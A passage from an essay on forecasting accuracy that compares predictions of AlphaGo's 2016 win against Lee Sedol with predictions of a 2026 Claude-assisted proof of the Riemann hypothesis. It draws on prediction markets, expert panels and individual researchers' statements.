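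General forecasters did better. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), a public contest question, opened on 2 February and attracted 571 forecasters. AlphaGo became the favourite on 9 February and stood at 65% on 8 March, the day before the first game. Metaculus stood at 64%. At those probabilities, AlphaGo's win was only 0.6 bits of surprise. The question's page shows a final forecast of 98%, but the question stayed open until 12 March, two days after AlphaGo won the second game, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016).

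Years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance against Lee, and he cited this as evidence that the result had surprised them. Readers pointed to the two records above, and Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters in particular, not everyone on those sites. He could be right, since the published figures don't separate the two groups, but the available records don't confirm his memory.

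DeepMind again had better information. Brundage thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, partly because Hassabis seemed confident and could compare the current program with the version that had played in October. Even so, David Silver, who helped lead the project, said only that his team would be "very disappointed" to lose.

### What the program ranks implied

A forecaster in early 2012 could also have calculated a date from public data by dividing the gap to the champion by the yearly gain in rank and adding the result to 2012. Ranks from before programs played on KGS, an online Go server, are poor evidence because programs seldom entered human tournaments. On KGS, the program Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, which is four ranks in three years, or 1.33 a year. But computer-go.info lists Zen at 3 dan in 2009, which would make the rate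 only 0.67 a year. The rate Bostrom later cited, one rank a year, is halfway between the two.

The gap between Zen and top professionals is harder to estimate. The American Go E-Journal reported that in March 2012 Zen beat a 9-dan professional with a five-stone handicap and then with four, which suggests a gap of about four stones. Two games are a small sample, and some players thought a KGS 5 dan was worth a European 3 dan. Adding two stones for that difference in rank and one for error in the handicap games gives seven. Counting one stone per rank, from 5 to 8 dan among amateurs and then through nine professional grades, would overstate the gap at twelve stones, because professional grades are much closer together than amateur ones.

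| Assumed gap in early 2012 | At 1.33 ranks a year | At 1 rank a year | At 0.67 ranks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 stones | 2015 | 2016 | 2018 |
| 7 stones | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 |
| 12 ranks | 2021 | 2024 | 2030 |

The same program's record can give any date from 2015 to 2030. Even at a fixed rate of one rank a year, the choice of gap moves the date by eight years. At that rate, Bostrom's forecast of a decade implies that he put the gap at about ten ranks in 2014, more than twice what the handicap games suggested. The smallest gap looks like the natural choice now that we know when AlphaGo won.

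The calculation would also have changed by 2015. In the forum discussion that June, one member put the best programs at around 6 dan, only one rank above Zen's level three years earlier. Programs could still beat professionals with four handicap stones but not with three, and Crazy Stone had lost a three-stone game in March. At one rank every three years, closing the remaining gap of three or four stones would take nine to twelve years, until 2024 to 2027. Brundage doubted that a proper extrapolation would ever have suggested ten years or more, but an extrapolation from the most recent three years would have suggested about that long. Coulom and the forum voters may therefore have read the public evidence sensibly.

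That evidence began to change just before DeepMind's announcement. A test version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range in January 2016, reportedly after its programmers added neural networks. A program from Facebook gained two or three ranks in a few months. Yamashita's 2011 forecast was nearly right partly because AlphaGo's jump made up for several slow years that he hadn't predicted.

### Outsiders, programmers and insiders

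This table compares the dated forecasts with Lee's defeat in March 2016.

| Made in | Forecaster | Expected date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut, astrophysicist | 2097 or later | At least 81 years late |
| 2007 | Hsu, chess-machine engineer | About 2017 | 1 year late |
| 2011 | Yamashita, Go programmer | 2015 | 1 year early |
| 2014 | Coulom, Go programmer | About 2024 | 8 years late |
| 2014 | Bostrom, philosopher | About 2024 | 8 years late |
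| February 2015 | Hassabis, as Matthews reported | About 2016 | None |
| June 2015 | Median of 21 forum voters | 2025 | 9 years late |

 

The evidence about outsiders is the weakest. Hut and Bostrom gave dates 73 years apart, so averaging them makes little sense. The 2012 audience saw a leading question, and nobody knows who voted. We can be fairly confident that many outsiders expected a long wait, but we don't know what a typical one believed. The Metaculus crowd, which had no inside information either, gave a much earlier date than most.

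The dated forecasts from people who built game-playing programs range from 2015 to about 2024, and Bowling's limit of five years falls within that range. These forecasts are good evidence against a consensus on "at least ten years". They are much weaker evidence that most programmers expected an earlier date, because Brundage chose Yamashita and Bowling to make that case, and Rossi and Manning remembered the opposite. Many people probably expected a wait of about ten years in 2014 and 2015, when public progress had slowed.

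The claim about insiders has the strongest support in the records. Matthews's post shows that DeepMind expected dramatic progress well before the Fan Hui match, although the year 2016 comes from his paraphrase. But this is one forecast by one team about its own project. If DeepMind had failed, few people would now look up what Hassabis said in Cambridge, and other laboratories may have made similar promises about Go that nobody remembers.

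## The Riemann hypothesis: forecasts up to the week of the proof

Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis are better documented than those about Go, which have to be reconstructed mostly from scattered remarks, because by 2026 several forecasting platforms and a standing panel had asked about the hypothesis or the group of problems it belongs to. However, few of their questions were about exactly what happened.

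In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only at inputs whose real part is ½. If so, the primes never stray far from their expected average frequency. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the conjecture with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the organisations behind Lean announced that the proof had passed their checks (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

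### A question about six problems

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each. Mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture when the LEAP panel answered a question about the other six in August and September 2025. The panelists gave the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. The table shows the experts' answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and those of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel.

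| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle half of experts | | 10% to 50% | 30% to 81% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The institute reports that superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to the experts. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* puts the median for 2030 at 20.5% among superforecasters and 20.4% among experts.

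The answers depend heavily on the rules. AI's help counted as substantial if five specialists would agree that its part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. A problem counted as solved only once the Clay Institute said so, which it does at least two years after a solution appears in a suitable publication. A solution therefore had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland gave 2% for that reason. The experts' median of 10% suggests that many overlooked the rule or gave it little weight.

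The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", even though AI helped to solve two of the problems in 2026. Mayland will get a better Brier score than the median expert, but the forecast was mostly about formal requirements. The 2030 question could be close, because Alpöge didn't release a conventional paper with his proof, so the two-year wait may not have begun. If it resolves "yes", the surprise will be 2.3 bits for the median expert and 1.3 for Mayland.

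Mayland based his 40% mainly on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 Hassabis said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Panellists with high forecasts often cited the statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed it. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that "we're very far away" from AI saying anything serious about the problems. OpenAI, a rival of DeepMind, solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, about two months later than Hassabis's upper estimate.

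### Any problem and this problem

Many of the panel's optimists were therefore thinking of Navier–Stokes, so we can learn little from their forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI helps to solve at least one of the six problems by 2030. If the six are equally likely and independent, each has a chance of about 3.7%. If the forecaster gives 15% to Navier–Stokes, each of the other five gets only about 1.2%. A Riemann proof by 2030 would then carry 6.4 bits of surprise instead of 4.8.

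In 2020 the Metaculus user isinlor asked, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* By November 2025, 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. On related questions, the median date for the next solution of any kind was September 2031, but the median for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, 28 years later. Only 21 people had answered the group of questions that included the Riemann hypothesis.

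Some crowds expected an early solution to one of the problems. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had closed to new forecasts by January 2025 at 58%. In July 2025, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, a Manifold market with 46 traders, gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029. Navier–Stokes carried less than one bit of surprise on either figure. Someone could quote these figures to show that forecasters expected the Millennium problems to be solved, or the LEAP median to show the opposite.

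The criteria explain part of the difference, but small crowds also produce strange forecasts. In October 2025, traders on *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 17% chance of a solution before 2026 and an 18% chance of one before 2027, which left one percentage point for all of 2026. The market had 16 traders, and probably none had tried to make its prices consistent.

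### Forecasts for the hypothesis itself

The main Metaculus question was when anyone, human or machine, would settle the Riemann hypothesis. The median forecast was in the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz allows for outdated forecasts and assumes the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

That seems right. Suppose 40% of the answers in November still dated from July, and a quarter of those gave a date before 2035. For the overall median to be 2035, two thirds of the newer answers must have given an earlier date. The active forecasters' median would then be some years before 2035, but not necessarily close to 2026.

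New forecasts from that autumn support the same conclusion. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. They answered in the panel's thirteenth survey, apparently after OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes, so outdated answers can't explain the low forecast. Split evenly among the five remaining problems, 10% leaves about 2% for the Riemann hypothesis, which makes its proof a surprise of 5.6 bits.

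A median of 2035 implies a 7.4% chance of a proof each year if the chance is constant, but a much lower chance for 2026 if the forecaster thought the missing ideas would take years to develop.

The smaller markets add little. *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a Manifold market with about twenty traders, put the chance of no proof at 86% at one point and 75% at another. The chance of a proof by people and AI together was 8% at the first reading and 20% at the second. With so few traders, one person's bet could account for the difference. Manifold traders priced *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* at 5% in December 2025 and 3% by April. They were right to doubt OpenAI, but the price doesn't show what they thought of Anthropic.

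Another small group of forecasters became more pessimistic as AI improved. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about an AI that solves a Millennium problem by itself and has the result published in a peer-reviewed journal.

| Recorded | Forecasters | Median | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 14 | December 2033 | 39% |
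| July 2025 | 16 | July 2036 | 28% |
| June 2026 | 17 | December 2035 | 26.5% |

The forecast chance of a proof before 2030 fell slightly between the last two readings, even though Olympiad gold and OpenAI's first well-known mathematical result came between them. Only one more person joined the forecast in that time. It is more likely that almost nobody revisited the question than that forecasters studied the new results and found them discouraging.

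### What mathematicians said

The most specific forecast from a mathematician came from Daniel Litt, who later conceded his bet about research papers. In an interview with Epoch AI, apparently recorded in late 2025, he put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at about 15%. He expected at most one Millennium problem to be solved in that time, and none by an AI working autonomously. AI progress had not changed his estimate much, because he had seen no sign that the models could form the new concepts he thought a proof would need.

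At a constant rate, a 15% chance over ten years is about 1.6% a year, so a proof within one year carries 6 bits of surprise. Litt was much closer about the method. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for certain curves, and he said that a proof for ordinary numbers should probably look like that one. But some of its steps make no sense for whole numbers. Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument, which proves the same simpler version, and says that Claude helped find a substitute for the step that would not carry over. Knowing roughly what a proof should look like had misled forecasters before. Litt recalled that when André Weil first proved the simpler version, people expected the full hypothesis to follow soon, but it took several more decades.

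His prediction about autonomous AI is harder to judge. Alpöge chose the approach and guided the early work, so the Riemann proof may not count as autonomous. Navier–Stokes may be a better test, although Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the model "had helped the company solve" it.

Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the best-known living mathematicians, suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Häggström dates the suggestion to about a month before the announcement, after OpenAI had released hundreds of results. Tao gave no probability, and Williams calls the remark speculation. In March, Tao had explained that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution probably needs a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. Someone who believed that would reasonably give less weight to AI's success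 on problems that needed neither.

Other remarks described an AI proof of the hypothesis as a warning sign but gave no date for it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet". Häggström had meant to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as another example, but when he looked it up, he found that it was about P versus NP.

### The signals of 2026

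By autumn the public had several new reasons to expect a proof sooner. The table lists them with the forecasts that followed.

| Date | What became public | Forecasts recorded afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | An OpenAI model resolves the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry | Metaculus median for Riemann in the 2040s in July |
| 10 August | Claude improves a partial result on the zeta function | A leading number theorist sees "no pathway" from it to the hypothesis |
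| September | OpenAI solves Navier–Stokes | Superforecasters give 10% to another Millennium problem by the end of the year |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases more than 700 manuscripts | Tao suggests 2050; Metaculus median about 2035 by mid-November |

The August result was probably the weakest mathematical evidence for the hypothesis, although it looked the closest to it. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros have a real part of ½, and an unreleased version of Claude raised this to 67.2%. *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* (Howlett, 2026) explains that even 100% would not have been enough, because a vanishingly small share of the zeros could still lie elsewhere. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said that "even being very optimistic" he saw no way to get from these methods to the hypothesis. He may well have been right, since he gave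 no date and the proof in November used a different method.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, but Claude soon gave up and turned to the easier question. It then tried 650 ideas that failed, with 60 copies of itself checking the work, while its human supervisors did little more than encourage it. So the public knew in August that a leading laboratory was willing to put substantial resources into the zeta function, but also that its model had failed at the main problem. A careful reader could have taken that failure as a reason to expect no proof in 2026.

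Few mathematicians were trying to prove the hypothesis, so the long history of failure is less informative than it looks. Howlett writes that most serious mathematicians would never attempt the problem because they considered it a waste of time. An AI can spend months on attempts that may come to nothing, which changes the rate of attempts as well as their quality. LEAP's more pessimistic panellists had relied on base rates, such as one solution among seven problems in 25 years, from a period when people made nearly all the attempts.

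Navier–Stokes was a stronger signal, since it was a Millennium problem and experts had doubted that AI could contribute to one. But many people already expected it to be solved first. The October papers were much broader in scope, and one concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, accepts that until November people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it.

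Of all these forecasts, only the Metaculus median for the Riemann hypothesis clearly moved, by at least five years between July and mid-November. The two readings are four months apart, so they don't show whether the August result, Navier–Stokes or the October papers caused the change. Tao and the superforecasters each answered only once, so their answers don't show whether they had expected an even longer wait in the summer.

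### Claude's own forecast

Mowshowitz also reproduces an exchange, posted by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance (one in 2,000) that an effort described to it would prove the hypothesis within 40 days. Claude called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

Even the Metaculus median of 7.4% a year implied a higher figure, about a 0.8% chance of a proof in any 40 days, which Claude would have called badly miscalibrated. The comparison is rough because the Metaculus question covered everyone's efforts, not just the one Claude was assessing. Claude's knowledge was also less recent than that of people who had followed the news up to November.

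When Claude later reviewed its answer, it recognised several mistakes, the largest being that it hadn't treated the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask about such a specific effort and such an odd number of days without a reason. The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from 6 October to 16 November, which is 41 days, so the question was probably modelled on what had already happened. If someone is a thousand times more likely to ask this question when the effort succeeded than when it did not, a forecaster who starts at 0.05% should move to about 33%.

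This makes the exchange poor evidence about what Claude would have forecast in early October. A human panellist who had missed the news could have made the same mistake, but most surveys don't contain such a clue, because their organisers don't know the answers either. The 0.5% ceiling is harder to excuse, because Claude could have had good reasons for a low estimate without having any for being so sure that higher ones were wrong. Mowshowitz calls its confidence "entirely unearned".

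### The jump in P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. After the Riemann proof, the real-money price for a solution before 2028 jumped from 5% to more than 50%. Unlike most of the other records, this jump shows how much some traders thought one result should affect their view of another.

A jump of that size can be coherent. Suppose a trader had given a 2% chance to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by November. Suppose the trader also thought the proof would come by then in one out of five futures where someone settles P versus NP before 2028. At the earlier price of 5%, both events happen in 1% of all futures. That is half of the 2% with a Riemann proof, so the price should rise to 50%. If the trader had said one in twenty instead of one in five, it should have risen only to 12.5%.

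But the prices for different deadlines were hard to reconcile. Mowshowitz thought the 16% price for a verified solution within 37 days was too high, and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. At the 37-day rate, the chance of a solution before 2028 would have been about 85%. Traders may have suspected that a laboratory already had an unannounced proof, which would have made a solution especially likely in the first few weeks. Or they may not have adjusted all the prices yet.

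A price so soon after a shock is weak evidence of what informed people believe. The first traders are likely to be the most excited, and the people who could correct them may not know the market exists. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI full time, learned of this market from someone else's post. Anyone who thinks 50% is too high must also tie up money for more than a year to profit. A price that stayed near 50% for several months, with many more people trading, would be stronger evidence.

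### What the laboratory knew

The proof started from a result about a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced publicly on 6 October, the first entry in Alpöge's timeline. The public also knew from August that Anthropic had an unreleased model capable of original work on the zeta function, and from September that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on their own solution to Navier–Stokes.

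Outsiders didn't know how quickly the work was progressing after 6 October. Alpöge's timeline records a series of advances that ended with a proof of the generalised hypothesis on 16 November, four days before he announced it. The proof probably already existed when the Metaculus forecast stood at 2035 in the last days before the announcement. Forecasters who looked only at public results misjudged both how far the work had got and how long a proof would take, much like the biologists who expected AI to need years to reach a level it had already passed.

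Some mathematicians outside the company had private information too. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof of more than 900 pages without AI and had shared his work with colleagues months earlier. He says the proof is far from ready. But the Metaculus question would have accepted a human proof, so anyone who had read the draft and thought it promising had a reason to forecast an earlier date than the crowd.

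Nearly eight months before the first victory in Go, a witness wrote down what DeepMind's founder expected. No comparable forecast from Anthropic is known for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that the proof needed far more mathematics than he had imagined as a student. He wrote this after succeeding, so it doesn't show what chance he would have given the project on 6 October.
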